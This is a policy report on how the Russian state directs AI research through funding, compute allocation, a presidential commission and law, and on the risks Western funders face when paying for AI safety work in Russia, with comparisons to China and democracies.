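# State direction of AI research in authoritarian countries and the risks of funding safety work there from abroad

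## What is being funded, by whom, and why the state matters

State direction of research is the use of money, law, appointments or access to computing to decide what research gets done. Every government with a science budget does some of it. It goes further where the government treats artificial intelligence as a strategic asset, as Russia, China and the United Arab Emirates do, and where researchers who would rather work on something else have no independent court or newspaper to turn to. Much of the money for AI safety work comes from a fairly small number of foundations, companies and governments in North America and Western Europe. If one of these funders pays for work inside an authoritarian state, both the funder and the state's government gain a say in it, and they may want different things.

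In 2024 a self-employed software engineer in Moscow asked for advice about leaving Russia on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. Most replies in the thread, *Weighing reputational and moral consequences of leaving*, advised going. One participant saw less reason to leave, arguing that Westerners tend to judge individuals on their own merits, so staying would hardly reduce the engineer's chance of a Western grant for AI safety work. The only exception was that sanctions (legal bans on payments to, or dealings with, named people, institutions or countries) might stop the funder from sending the money. Another participant replied that being Russian and being located in Russia are different things. For projects inside the country, this participant wrote, sanctions matter and so do "potential problems of governance with the Russian state", because Putin understands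 the importance of AI and the government takes an interest in AI projects.

It matters a lot which of them was right. If sanctions are the only obstacle, the problem is legal, and once lawyers have solved it, a funder can treat a team in Moscow like one in Munich. If the state's interest is also an obstacle, a legal payment may still fund something other than what the funder wanted. Neither participant offered evidence, and the second did not explain how a president's interest in AI would affect a small research team. Someone else in the thread came closer to a mechanism by asking what would stop people with powerful connections from taking over a successful company. But a profitable company is worth much more than a research grant, so it would take further argument to show that the same worry applies to grants.

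### Terms

An authoritarian state is one whose rulers cannot lose power through free elections and face no effective check from courts or press. The best-known academic classification is probably the one from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a project based at the University of Gothenburg. Its researchers sort countries into four groups, from closed autocracy to liberal democracy, largely on the judgement of country experts. They have placed Russia among the electoral autocracies, which hold multiparty elections that are neither free nor fair, and China and the United Arab Emirates among the closed autocracies. Experts can disagree, and a country near a cut-off can switch groups when little has changed. The bigger limitation for a funder is that the label applies to a whole country, so a defence ministry laboratory and a small informal group of researchers in the same city get the same one.

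That is why this report relies mainly on a second term, "state-linked institution". It means a university, institute or company that the state can steer through ownership, budget, appointments or licences, whether or not the state has done so. American officials drew a similar line after the invasion of Ukraine. The White House's *Guidance on Scientific and Technological Cooperation with the Russian Federation* (2022) told US government bodies to wind down research ties with institutions affiliated with the Russian government and with individuals who continued to work for them. That approach treats researchers according to who employs them, whatever their own views.

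External funding is money for research from a foreign foundation, government, company or individual. AI safety research is work meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm their developers did not intend. Much of it is called alignment, which the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes as the question of how to build AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human control. The institute's Alignment Project, an international programme that began in July 2025, gives an idea of the scale of outside funding elsewhere. It has announced its first 60 grants and has £27 million in total support.

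### The path of a grant

Suppose a private Western foundation wants to give $200,000 over two years to a team of three at an institute in Moscow. The team works on interpretability, which means trying to find out which components of a trained neural network produce which behaviour. Of the $200,000, $140,000 would go to stipends (about $23,000 a year for each person), $40,000 to processors and $20,000 to the institute's overheads. The institute pays the three their ordinary salaries from its state funding, and it will own the processors.

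The case is hypothetical, but the sum is normal for the field. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers sixteen months of spending by the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many small grants to individuals working on AI safety and other long-run risks. It lists $195,000 for a year of seed funding for a new interpretability organisation and $50,000 for six months of one person's research into the internal circuits of a small model.

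The foundation's people are the first who can refuse a grant, and several of them may be involved in the decision. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, for example, a changing group of independent assessors recommends grants. The donors' priorities guide the assessors, who can still support applications outside them. The funder's home government can also forbid the payment. A refusal at this point does little harm, because nobody in Moscow has yet turned down other work or signed anything.

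The money then often goes through an intermediary. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, describes in *Grantmaking* how it passes on $12 million from the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy to researchers nominated by established experts. The Long-Term Future Fund is not a legal entity, so a donor to it in 2023 was legally giving to one of two charities, Effective Ventures in Britain or its American sister. Such a host answers to regulators and can overrule the people who picked the grant. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) report says that the fund's managers recommended 23 grants that spring and that their host at the time, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), approved 21. One of the other two did not meet the legal requirements for grants to individuals, but a private donor funded it. CEA was still undecided about the second when a private donor paid for that too.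 A team in Moscow could not count on a private donor stepping in, because a second donor from the same country would face the same sanctions.

At least one Russian researcher has lost a grant at this step. The researcher described the loss in March 2022, weeks into the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, in comments under *Let Russians go abroad*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to direct charity by evidence, and its donors supply a good deal of the philanthropic money in AI safety.) A grantmaker the researcher called SAF had made an AI safety grant through a legal entity called SEE. The grant fell through because of sanctions, without any Russian official intervening, and the grantmakers asked for the remaining money back. By 15 March they had dropped that demand, but the researcher was still looking for a job. One reader thought the cancellation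 "terribly risk-averse". Another thought the law had left no choice and expected a different donor to step in. Nobody in the thread explained which rule applied, or whether SAF or SEE made the decision.

Control passes to the Russian side at the host institution. In the hypothetical case, the institute's director decides who may use the processors and how many hours the three must spend on other projects, and the state helps choose the director. Access to machines can change quickly. *Putin’s Daughter Takes Control of Closed AI Hub* (The Moscow Times, 2026) describes how an institute, a new faculty, a research centre and a supercomputer at Moscow State University came under the control of one director, Katerina Tikhonova, an alleged daughter of the president. The original investigation, T-invariant's *“Sovereign” AI on Chinese Chips*, found that the new system left out most of the university's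 scientists and the computing centre whose specialists had assembled the university's first three supercomputers.

The host can also redirect money without breaking any condition of the grant. Suppose the institute had already set aside $40,000 of its own for processors. If the foundation buys them, the institute can spend its $40,000 elsewhere, including on a project the foundation would never support. Economists call this fungibility, and it is not specific to Russia. Caleb Parikh of the Long-Term Future Fund raised the problem when considering a $72,827 workshop in Japan that the London company Conjecture wanted to run. In the report by Bergal and colleagues, Parikh wrote that organisations with flexible budgets have a reason to show funders their most attractive project and then move the money they would have spent on it to something less useful. For that reason, and because of doubts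 about the company, Parikh valued the grant at about a quarter of what it might otherwise have been worth, without claiming that the figure was reliable. The fund still made the grant. In Moscow, the freed money would be in a state-linked budget, and the funder would be far less likely to learn how it was spent.

A funder can bypass the host institute by paying the researchers personally, as many funders in this field do. This stops the institute from controlling the grant, but the three researchers still use its machines, answer to its director and live under Russian law. They can shift towards a topic that pleases whoever decides on their next contract, or drop one that might attract attention. They can also emigrate before the project ends, which the foundation may welcome, though the institute would keep the processors.

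The published result comes last. An institute can insist on clearing a paper before publication and can delay it indefinitely. The authors can leave out whatever might cause them trouble, and a reader abroad would have no way of noticing. Once the paper is public, nobody can stop anyone from using it, whether a safety team in London or a Russian ministry. Unpublished know-how stays with the three researchers and their colleagues.

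The funder's side can stop the grant early, while most of the money is still in the funder's account, but the Russian side can still redirect the grant late in its term. Checks done only before the first transfer therefore address the sanctions problem fairly well but hardly address the governance problem.

### The public record

Public sources show very few cases in which any of this has been tested. Bergal and colleagues count 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023 and list most of them by name, purpose, amount and month, but not by country. Some of the descriptions mention a place (Prague, Buenos Aires, Sweden, Canada), and none mentions Russia. Surnames would not reliably identify recipients living there, since many belong to émigrés and people whose families left generations ago. A further 52 recipients, who received $1.41 million in total, asked the fund not to publish a report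 on their grants. Someone living in Moscow would have better reasons than most to ask for that, so the lack of any mention of Russia is only weak evidence that nobody there received a grant.

One entry does match a known Russian applicant, Viktoria Malyasova, who received $4,400 from the fund in 2022 to study a branch of alignment theory before a training programme. Malyasova has written about turning to AI safety as protests in Russia dwindled and moving to Germany to avoid supporting the war through taxes.

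The largest documented grant to a group in Russia went to Kocherga, a Moscow community centre, and paid for no research. Visitors paid by the minute and could attend talks, discussion groups and courses on clear thinking. In *Rationalist Community Hub in Moscow*, a 2018 retrospective and appeal for donations, its organiser wrote that the centre held 40 to 50 events a month, cost about $8,700 a month to run and had almost no cash left. The organiser argued, among other things, that a dollar would go further in Moscow than in California because rents and salaries were lower. When a reader suggested applying for a grant from the effective altruism movement, the organiser worried that Kocherga was not a non-profit, and had heard that non-profits in Russia "can be politically complicated". The reader replied that most recipients of such grants were private individuals anyway.

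In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund gave the centre's team $50,000, enough for nearly six months at the 2018 rate of spending. Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who wrote up the decision, saw some value in having people who could pursue opportunities open only to those in Russia or to Russian speakers, especially in policy, but found such work hard to judge. In the areas Habryka felt able to judge, the fund manager thought most progress would come from the English-speaking world and the important question was how talent could move there from Russia. Some people in Moscow had independently reached the same view. According to the retrospective's organiser, a small effective altruism group had met at the centre from 2016, and the members who cared most about AI safety mainly wanted to study mathematics and computer science and "eventually relocate to work for MIRI or something" (the Machine Intelligence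 Research Institute in Berkeley). The group gradually stopped meeting. The centre closed its rooms during the pandemic and continued online for two years, until the organiser left the country after the war began. The project has been mostly inactive since.

After 2022, nearly all the traces are of people leaving Russia. In *AI researchers from Russia looking for a new home*, a group of AI researchers asked for jobs and help with relocation. The group later asked, in *Is it possible to find venture capital for AI research org*, whether anyone would finance a start-up doing fundamental research with a focus on alignment. The *Long-Term Future Fund* page on Manifund, a website where donors back individual projects, lists about $10,500 for cheap office space for AI safety researchers in Serbia. The organiser's reasons for choosing Serbia include visa rules that favour Russian and Chinese visitors.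 Posts under the EA Forum's *Russia* tag up to late 2024 are mostly about the war, nuclear risk and emigration, and none of their titles mentions a grant for AI safety work in Russia.

Yet AI safety work continues in Moscow. Monoid AI Safety Hub's *Announcement* invited applications for a free Russian-language course on evaluating AI systems, scheduled for March to June 2026, online and at the hub's premises in the city. It was the hub's seventh course on AI safety, and the organisers expected 100 to 150 participants. Most of the exercises use Inspect, an open-source testing library that the British government's AI Security Institute maintains. The organisers thank the people who helped write the curriculum and build the exercises, but do not say who pays for the course.

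## Why governments want to direct AI research

In September 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Writers have since quoted the remark as proof that authoritarian governments care about AI, but it does not explain why they care. A government's reasons affect which researchers it will try to steer. An army that needs drones to fly through radio jamming would steer different researchers than a censor who wants a language model with the approved opinions about history.

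Most governments that direct AI research want some mix of military use, independence from foreign suppliers, control of information and opponents, and economic growth. Russian officials tend to call all four "sovereignty", which makes them harder to tell apart.

Putin's emphasis has changed since 2017. In November 2023, according to Reuters' *Putin says West can't have AI monopoly* (2023), he warned against a Western monopoly and complained that some Western search systems and models ignored or cancelled Russian language and culture. Sokolov, in *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*, quotes a speech from November 2025 in which Putin called "critical dependence on foreign AI systems" unacceptable. RBC's *Путин пересмотрел свои слова о «властелине мира» в сфере ИИ* (2026) presents part of his speech on 26 November 2026 at AI Journey, the annual conference of the state-owned bank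 Sber, as a retreat from his earlier claim that a monopoly in AI would make its holder "ruler of the world". He now said, conveniently for the president of a country that cannot build the newest models, that even those models do not guarantee superiority without people and autonomous systems working together.

Speeches alone are weak evidence of motive. In *The rise of AI sovereignty*, Asmolov (2026) treats Putin's statements on AI as a form of reflexive control, a Soviet term for shaping an adversary's perceptions so that they act as one wants. Asmolov finds three themes in the statements: that AI gives a country power over others, that Western AI endangers the culture of those who use it, and that AI makes the state work better. If Asmolov is right, Putin is partly talking to foreigners, and what the Russian state buys, builds and rations is a better guide to its motives, though much of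 that is secret.

### Military use

Much of what the Russian military wants from AI is a response to radio jamming. A soldier steers an ordinary attack drone over a radio link, and when the other side jams the link, the drone is usually lost. A drone that can recognise terrain and targets with its own camera and processor does not need the link.

Russia has probably already used a fully autonomous weapon of this kind, the V2U, according to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026), a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Ukrainian analysts who examined intercepted V2Us found enough computing power on board to run recognition and decision software, but none of the communication parts an operator would need. In combat, the drones flew through jamming, picked targets independently and seemed to coordinate in groups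 using visual markings. Russia has kept using them despite civilian casualties. Most of this evidence comes from Ukraine, which has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons, but the missing radio parts are physical evidence and harder to dispute than accounts of how a drone behaved.

None of this requires a leading AI industry. Sokolov, a military analyst based in Kyiv, identifies the V2U's processor as an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small robotics module that anyone in most countries can buy. T-invariant's *“Sovereign” Means Military* (2025) argues that Russia's "sovereign AI" prioritizes military applications while the country falls behind in supercomputers and large language models. The war has also narrowed the military's plans. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* describes a shift from one comprehensive automated command system towards software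 for particular battlefield tasks.

The state often gets involved late in a technology's development. Bondar describes how civilian engineers and volunteers built the Molniya drone at what the report calls the "garage" level, and how officials financed, standardised and mass-produced it after it had worked at the front. Bondar also finds that Russia integrates AI best in companies that sell to both civilian and military customers, because they have more varied data and can test more often. A researcher with no connection to the defence ministry can still produce something the ministry will want, and the ministry can wait until it works. A foreign funder that screens only for military affiliation at the start of a grant would miss this risk.

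The Kremlin seems to want a closer connection between AI and defence from the outset. www1.ru's *The Kremlin Discusses a Complete Transition to Sovereign AI* (2026), a short item that relies on the Kremlin press service, describes an April 2026 meeting about linking AI to national defence. At the meeting, Putin asked for foundation models (large models trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks) that Russians would develop and train without foreign algorithm libraries. Sokolov adds that the state armaments programme for 2027–2036 provides for AI in air defence, electronic warfare and even the strategic nuclear forces. Such a programme only sets out intentions, and Russia has often failed to carry out its plans.

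### Independence from foreign suppliers

At AI Journey in 2026, Putin argued that Russia should have independent AI technology. RIA Novosti's *Путин призвал добиваться независимости ИИ-технологий в России* (2026) quotes him as saying that Russia must not return to a situation in which somebody can "press a button" and everything stops working. He considered it no less dangerous for outsiders to use a program secretly for their own purposes, and connected both worries to the foreign partners who "simply left" and put Russian businesses in a difficult position.

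The fear has some basis. Western companies left Russia after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and Western governments banned exports of advanced chips to the country. Nvidia can now use network delays to tell which country a chip is in and can block chips in Russia, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026), which draws on reporting by the exiled newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe. Information can also leak abroad through foreign models. Sokolov describes a December 2025 meeting at which the technology entrepreneur Igor Ashmanov warned Putin that officials who used Western language models for daily work would give away state secrets.

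Independence comes in degrees, however. A Russian company that rents an American model over the internet can lose access overnight. If the company downloads the weights of a Chinese model (the numbers that store what the model learned in training), the developer cannot take them back but does not have to release the next version. The drafters of Russia's 2026 AI law allowed for this by creating one category for models under full Russian control and another for models with open-source foreign parts.

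A ministry that fears foreigners could switch off the technology it relies on has good reason to pay Russian engineers to rebuild things that already exist abroad, work that few scientific funders would want to support. It also has reason to distrust foreign grants, since foreigners can cut those off too. A Russian researcher lost an AI safety grant to sanctions in March 2022, which is more or less the kind of cutoff Putin described.

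### Control of information and of opponents

Putin's other main complaint in the November 2026 speech was about values. Kommersant's *Путин призвал обучать ИИ-модели на отечественных ценностях* (2026) reports that he said Russian models must learn from Russian values, because otherwise AI would "suggest" foreign ones to millions of people. Putin asked public bodies and scientific and cultural institutions to digitise more training material, and said that the sovereignty of "our thinking" was at stake as well as technological independence.

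A model's answers depend on the texts and human judgements used to train it, and a Russian might reasonably object if all of these came from California. But Russia has no free elections, so its government decides which values count as Russian. Sokolov cites an extreme proposal from Konstantin Malofeev, a nationalist ideologue, for a model trained on Orthodox texts, a sixteenth-century household manual and the works of the philosopher Alexander Dugin. The proposal is not policy, and Malofeev holds no office that would let him carry it out.

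The best evidence that governments buy AI to control opponents comes from China. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) asked in *AI-tocracy* whether local police buy more facial recognition after unrest, whether the purchases reduce later unrest, and what happens to the companies that sell it. They used GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports, to identify 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They matched these by place and date with government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019, and collected the software registrations of 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition companies. In 28,023 of the contracts, police and other public security bodies bought from these companies.

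Their basic equation is:

AI(i, t+1) = β · Unrest(i, t) + α(t) + γ(i) + δ(t) · X(i) + error

Here *i* is a prefecture (an administrative area below the province) and *t* is a quarter of a year. The term α(t) controls for anything that changed across the whole country in that quarter, γ(i) controls for permanent differences between prefectures, and X(i) stands for local characteristics, such as income and population, whose effect can change over time. The coefficient β measures whether a prefecture buys more police AI than usual after a quarter with more unrest than usual.

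Unrest has a clear but not enormous effect on procurement. An increase of one standard deviation in unrest is associated with an increase of about 0.20 of a standard deviation in procurement the next quarter. Based on the paper's averages, about 18 additional incidents come with roughly 0.7 of an additional contract, in places that sign 1.7 contracts a quarter on average.

Something else, such as rapid growth, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. To address this, Beraja and colleagues predicted local unrest from combinations of 18 weather variables and from whether unrest occurred elsewhere in China on the same day, then used only the predicted part of local unrest. The estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38. The method's obvious weakness is that bad weather can also hurt the local economy and the government's revenue, but controlling for both barely changed the result.

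Police purchases of AI seem to reduce protest. Weather that normally draws people out to protest drew fewer of them where the police had already acquired more AI. AI bought by other public bodies, such as schools and hospitals, did not have this effect. Police forces with more AI also hired fewer new staff and shifted towards desk jobs.

The companies gained too. Two years after its first "politically motivated" contract, a company had produced about 10 more software products, an increase of 48.6%, and some of the increase was in software for commercial customers. It also became three times as likely to start exporting. A contract counted as "politically motivated" if a public security body signed it after a quarter of above-median unrest in its prefecture. The paper acknowledges that the officials' motives were not observed.

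*Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) offers an explanation, based on data, of how a police contract could help a company sell software to shops. In its model, a company makes both government and commercial software. It can use some inputs, such as surveillance video or an algorithm trained on it, for both products at once, but others, such as an engineer's working day, for only one. A police contract therefore provides useful data but also takes engineers away from commercial work, so its net effect on commercial software could be positive or negative.

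To find out, they compared police contracts from prefectures with many surveillance cameras and those with few. All the companies in the comparison had won a police contract, so the money, prestige and connections that come with one should largely cancel out. Companies with access to more video produced about 2 more commercial products over three years than the others. An earlier version of the paper, *Data-intensive innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2021), warned that a surveillance state's demand for AI could also distort innovation and draw resources away from other work. *AI-tocracy* tested for such damage to companies without contracts and found none.

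Only part of the argument in these studies applies to Russia. Russian police could respond to protests by buying facial recognition, using imported parts. But the effect on innovation in China depended on an industry of thousands of companies with customers outside the government, and on good access to hardware before the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China. Russia has neither. The data also end before the boom in language models, and they cover purchases from companies, not what happens to researchers who decline to take part. Even for China, Beraja and colleagues do not claim that repression is the main source of innovation in AI, and they point out that the risk of the state seizing a successful business could outweigh the benefits they measured.

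### Growth, and the rationing of chips and people

All governments want growth, and Russia's has particular reasons to look for it in AI. In 2016 German Gref, the head of Sber, said the digital economy could be an alternative to dependence on oil and gas (Kiselev, *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, 2026). Ten years later the labour shortage had become a further reason. Putin told the AI Journey audience that AI could help Russia overcome its limited population, and proposed a public-private scheme for building data centres quickly, according to reports published alongside Vedomosti's *Что сказал Путин о стратегии развития ИИ, суверенных моделях и запретах* (2026). He wants AI in every area of the economy and of people's lives, according to Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026).

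Private investors may not pay for all this. Putin said that AI needs colossal investment with no guarantee of a return, and that banks should take that into account (RIA Novosti, *Развитие ИИ требует колоссальных инвестиций, заявил Путин*, 2026). The state owns Russia's largest bank. A state gains more say over the work as it pays for more of it.

Shortages of computing power and specialists give the Russian state even more reason to direct AI research. According to Bondar, Russia's national AI strategy aims to raise computing capacity from 0.073 exaflops to 1 exaflop by 2030, and the number of AI specialists graduating each year from 3,048 in 2022 to 15,500. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second. About a thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips would meet the whole national computing target if it refers to the low-precision arithmetic common in AI training, or perhaps fifteen thousand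 if it refers to the high-precision arithmetic of traditional supercomputing. Either number is small for a country of Russia's size. Unofficial imports of AI servers fell from thousands in 2024 to dozens in 2026, according to bne IntelliNews, and utilities in the Moscow region are refusing to connect new data centres to the grid.

When ten teams apply for computers that can serve only two, whoever allocates the computers decides which research gets done, without having to forbid any. The LessWrong discussion of whether the Russian state's interest in AI would affect a small safety project left out this mechanism. Allocation can affect a three-person interpretability team that Putin has never heard of, if the team is in the same queue as a language model for Sber and a contract for the defence ministry. A foreign funder could get around the queue by buying processors for the team, if sanctions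 allowed it, but the processors would be scarce equipment in a state-linked institution.

The growth motive can also help independent researchers. Bondar reports that the strategy calls for 450 papers a year at leading conferences and another 450 in journals by 2030. An institute director who has to meet part of that target has a reason to let researchers publish openly and work on topics that foreign reviewers like. Military use and fear of foreign influence are reasons to restrict both. Which motive matters more probably depends on the institute and the topic.

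### Russia's position

Sergey Boyarsky, who chairs the Russian parliament's committee on information policy, told colleagues in 2026 that the three countries in the AI race were China, the United States and Russia. Figures collected by bne IntelliNews and Sokolov appear inconsistent with that claim.

| Measure | Russia | Elsewhere | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending in 2026 | $1.5–2.5 billion on AI hardware, all companies | $635–665 billion in capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta | bne IntelliNews |
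| Data-centre power | 1.2–1.7 gigawatts, all data centres | 1.3 gigawatts at one xAI campus near Memphis | bne IntelliNews |
| Chip manufacturing | 28 nanometres, planned by 2030 | 3 nanometres, already in use by AI leaders | Sokolov |
| Rank in Tortoise Media's 2024 AI index | 31st of 83 | United States first, China second | Sokolov |

The spending comparison exaggerates the gap, because the American total includes buildings and ordinary cloud services. But even if only a tenth of that total went on AI hardware, the four companies would still be spending at least 25 times as much as all of Russia. Sokolov also cites an estimate that Russia is three to five years behind the United States and China in generative AI. The estimate comes from a centre at the Higher School of Economics in Moscow that the government set up to monitor its AI policy, so it is unlikely to be biased against Russia.

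Russian models depend heavily on Chinese ones. Novaya Gazeta Europe tested five of them and concluded that the developers of four, including Yandex, T-Bank and the phone operator MTS, had started from Qwen, a model that the Chinese company Alibaba releases openly. The fifth, Sber's GigaChat, failed some fairly basic tasks, and its developers acknowledge taking inspiration from China's DeepSeek V3. Novaya Gazeta Europe is an exiled opposition newspaper and may be unsympathetic to Russian developers, but Yandex confirms the main point in its own documentation, saying that starting from Qwen's weights cuts training time by an order of magnitude. That is a sensible engineering decision, but it is hard to reconcile with Boyarsky's claim of a three-country race.

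The strategy is more modest than the politicians' statements. In Bondar's reading, it names the United States and China as leaders, acknowledges Russia's limited access to computing and foreign cooperation, and focuses on applying models that others developed. Russia's military hardware also depends on foreign companies. Of 705 AI-related components that Bondar counted in Russian drones and other unmanned systems, more than half came from companies headquartered in the United States, and less than 9% from China.

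Kiselev, an economist writing for the Carnegie Endowment, blames weak institutions. Kiselev argues that without secure property and independent courts, a successful technology company tempts powerful people to seize it, and talented founders go elsewhere. Kiselev's example is Iran, where technology companies prospered in the 2010s until members of the elite expropriated them. This partly answers the question, raised in the LessWrong thread, of what would stop powerful people from taking over a successful company, since apparently little stopped them in Iran.

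Kiselev claims that regimes run by a small circle are "destined for technological stagnation", but China is hard to explain if that is a general law. Beraja and colleagues offer a possible explanation, since a government that needs an industry to stay in power may have reason to protect it. Russia's government may have the same need but lack such an industry. War, sanctions and emigration all hit Russia within a few years, and it is hard to know how much of its lag would remain without them.

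A state with a weak AI sector still takes an interest in its researchers. A government with several thousand capable people in a field can leave most of them alone and still get what it wants, but if it has only a few hundred, each one is worth some attention. Dependence on foreign models may also create demand for interpretability, since someone has to check whether an imported model does anything its users have not asked for.

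### The same motives in democracies

The US government plainly shares three of the four motives. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, paid for much of the early work behind the internet, which Beraja and colleagues mention as a case of a democratic state strengthening both itself and commercial innovation. American export controls exist partly to keep the country ahead in chips. As for controlling opponents, police forces in democracies also buy facial recognition, and some officers would probably like fewer protests, but a mayor who used the technology against the opposition could lose a lawsuit or the next election.

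A recent dispute over cryptography is a closer comparison. In early December 2026 The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had discovered. On 5 December they published a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, but did not announce a pause. They wrote that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to prevent their models from helping to develop new attacks.

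If the report is accurate, a security agency tried to decide what AI researchers in a democracy should work on and with whom, for reasons a Russian official would understand. But the public learned of the request within days, and the companies could respond in their own names without announcing that they would comply. One would not expect either in Moscow, where a request from the FSB, Russia's domestic security agency, to Sber would reach managers whom the state can replace.

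Still, the episode proves less than it seems to. The companies did restrict access, which may have been part of what the agency wanted, and they could have slowed down quietly without announcing a pause. They are also two of the richest AI companies in the world. A small American laboratory that depends on a defence contract, or a foreign student on a visa, might find it much harder to refuse.

Americans can also sue the government. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged export rules that required a government licence to publish an encryption program. A federal appeals panel ruled in Bernstein's favour in 1999 on free-speech grounds. The court later agreed to rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules first. The case took years and good lawyers, but Bernstein could keep working as a researcher throughout.

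Some dissent about AI policy remains in Russia. Natalya Kasperskaya, the president of the software company InfoWatch and a prominent industry lobbyist, published a scathing review of the 2026 AI law on Telegram, writing that it ignored security and had almost no protections for citizens' rights. But Kasperskaya has a company and a public position, and she was asking for more safeguards in a law the state already wanted. A junior researcher who publicly refused a defence project would face a different sort of risk. Even wealth offers limited protection in a state without independent courts. Beraja and colleagues cite Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, who they say spent months in detention after angering the Chinese Communist Party.

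Democratic and authoritarian governments therefore differ less in what they want from researchers than in what researchers can do about it. Refusing, suing and publishing are all much easier in a democracy, though not equally easy for everyone. Leaving is often possible even under authoritarian rule, and a great many Russian specialists have done it. Some have done very well. Kiselev cites Nebius, the Dutch computing company set up by Yandex's founder, which has a multi-billion-dollar agreement with Microsoft. But the people most willing to refuse the state were probably among the most likely to leave, and a foreign funder looking for partners in Moscow now has fewer of them to choose from than in 2021.

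## How the Russian state steers AI research

The Russian government steers AI research mostly by choosing which work to fund and who gets scarce equipment. It also has a national strategy, a presidential commission and, since July 2026, a federal law on large AI models. These attract more attention abroad, but grant competitions usually matter more to small research groups.

### The strategy and the commission

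Putin approved Russia's first national AI strategy in October 2019 through the decree *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (President of the Russian Federation, 2019), which set goals for 2024 and 2030. He revised the strategy in February 2024. Balakirev (2026), in *Путин предложил обновить стратегию РФ по ИИ, рассчитанную до 2036 года*, reports that on 26 November 2026 Putin proposed another update, which would extend the strategy to 2036, along with a national action plan.

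The strategy binds ministries, and it affects researchers when a ministry uses one of the strategy's targets as a reason to give or withhold money. This has happened with the target for papers at leading conferences, which Dmitry Chernyshenko, the deputy prime minister responsible for science, cited in 2025 when explaining why the government was still paying for university AI centres. A laboratory that ignores the strategy breaks no rule, but its director may be asked to justify this.

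Official policy was once more open to foreign money. *Development of Artificial Intelligence*, an older notice from the Russian Ministry of Economic Development, describes a plan to absorb foreign capital and knowledge. It also announces a government subcommittee on AI co-chaired by the economy minister and German Gref of the bank Sber, which gave a banker a formal role in AI policy well before the present commission existed.

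Putin ordered his government to create a "headquarters" for the AI industry in November 2025. According to the law firm KKMP's *Establishment of a headquarters in Russia to lead the AI industry* (2025), he thought the existing analytical centre, formally under the digital ministry, lacked the administrative resources to manage the industry. He established the headquarters as a presidential commission in February 2026. Meduza's *Putin appoints FSB chief, defense minister, and his ex-bodyguard* (2026) lists among its members the defence minister, the director of the FSB, the finance minister, Gref and Tigran Khudaverdyan, a former executive of the internet company Yandex. The commission coordinates federal agencies, the central bank, regional governments and other organisations that develop or use AI. It also analyses threats from AI and coordinates measures to "neutralize" them.

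According to the Kremlin's *Заседание Комиссии по вопросам развития технологий искусственного интеллекта* (2026), the commission first met on 15 May 2026 and discussed how to sell Russian AI abroad and how to introduce it across the economy between 2027 and 2030. The participants agreed that the products of Sber and Yandex are among the best in the world, a view that the commission's membership may help explain. Gref of Sber and Khudaverdyan, whom the Kremlin's *Meeting of the Commission on the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2026) describes as an adviser to Yandex's chief executive, both attended the second meeting on 15 July.

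A government subcommittee under the commission probably matters more to researchers. Its tasks include writing criteria for Russian AI models, planning data centres and designing state support, according to KKMP's *The Russian government has established a subcommittee* (2026). Its members include the science minister and representatives of the defence ministry and the FSB. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko headed the subcommittee and co-chaired the commission until November 2026, when Chernyshenko replaced him in both posts, according to Balakirev and Life's *Путин изменил состав комиссии по ИИ* (2026). Chernyshenko, who has promoted the university centres, thus gained a say over computing and model criteria as well.

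None of this shows that the commission reviews individual research projects. A small team would notice the commission only if its decisions changed what the host institute could buy or which proposals a ministry would fund.

### Grants and the research programme

The Russian state funds university AI centres through a competition. The economic development ministry ran the third round, and Skoltech (2025), a technical university outside Moscow, announced that it was one of the seven winners. Each winner gets about 301 million roubles for 2025 and 375 million for 2026, or roughly $8.5 million in total at the exchange rate of the time. Industrial partners must add at least 30% of the budget every year.

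That is about forty times the $200,000 that a foreign foundation might give an interpretability team. A foundation that funds a few people at such a centre is therefore a very junior partner, and the centre's director has good reason to put the ministry's wishes first. Industry's share adds another pressure, because companies rarely pay for studies that only other researchers will read. Skoltech's programme fits this pattern. It centres on a system of AI agents that do engineering work, such as producing and checking technical drawings, with trials in the oil and gas industry. But it also includes research on reducing false answers from language models, so the conditions leave some room for work relevant to AI safety.

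The state can change direction quickly because the grants are short. Maxim Kolesnikov, a deputy economy minister, said in 2024 that the first round of centres would lose their support that year and that the ministry would hold a new selection instead of extending it automatically. By Chernyshenko's account, the first round focused on strong, trustworthy and ethical AI, and the second on applied work in areas such as health care and transport. The third concentrates on foundation models and multi-agent systems. Chernyshenko claimed that the centres produce nearly half of Russia's AI research. He has an interest in a high figure, but even if the share is only a third, a ministry can influence a large part of the field by rewriting one set of competition rules.

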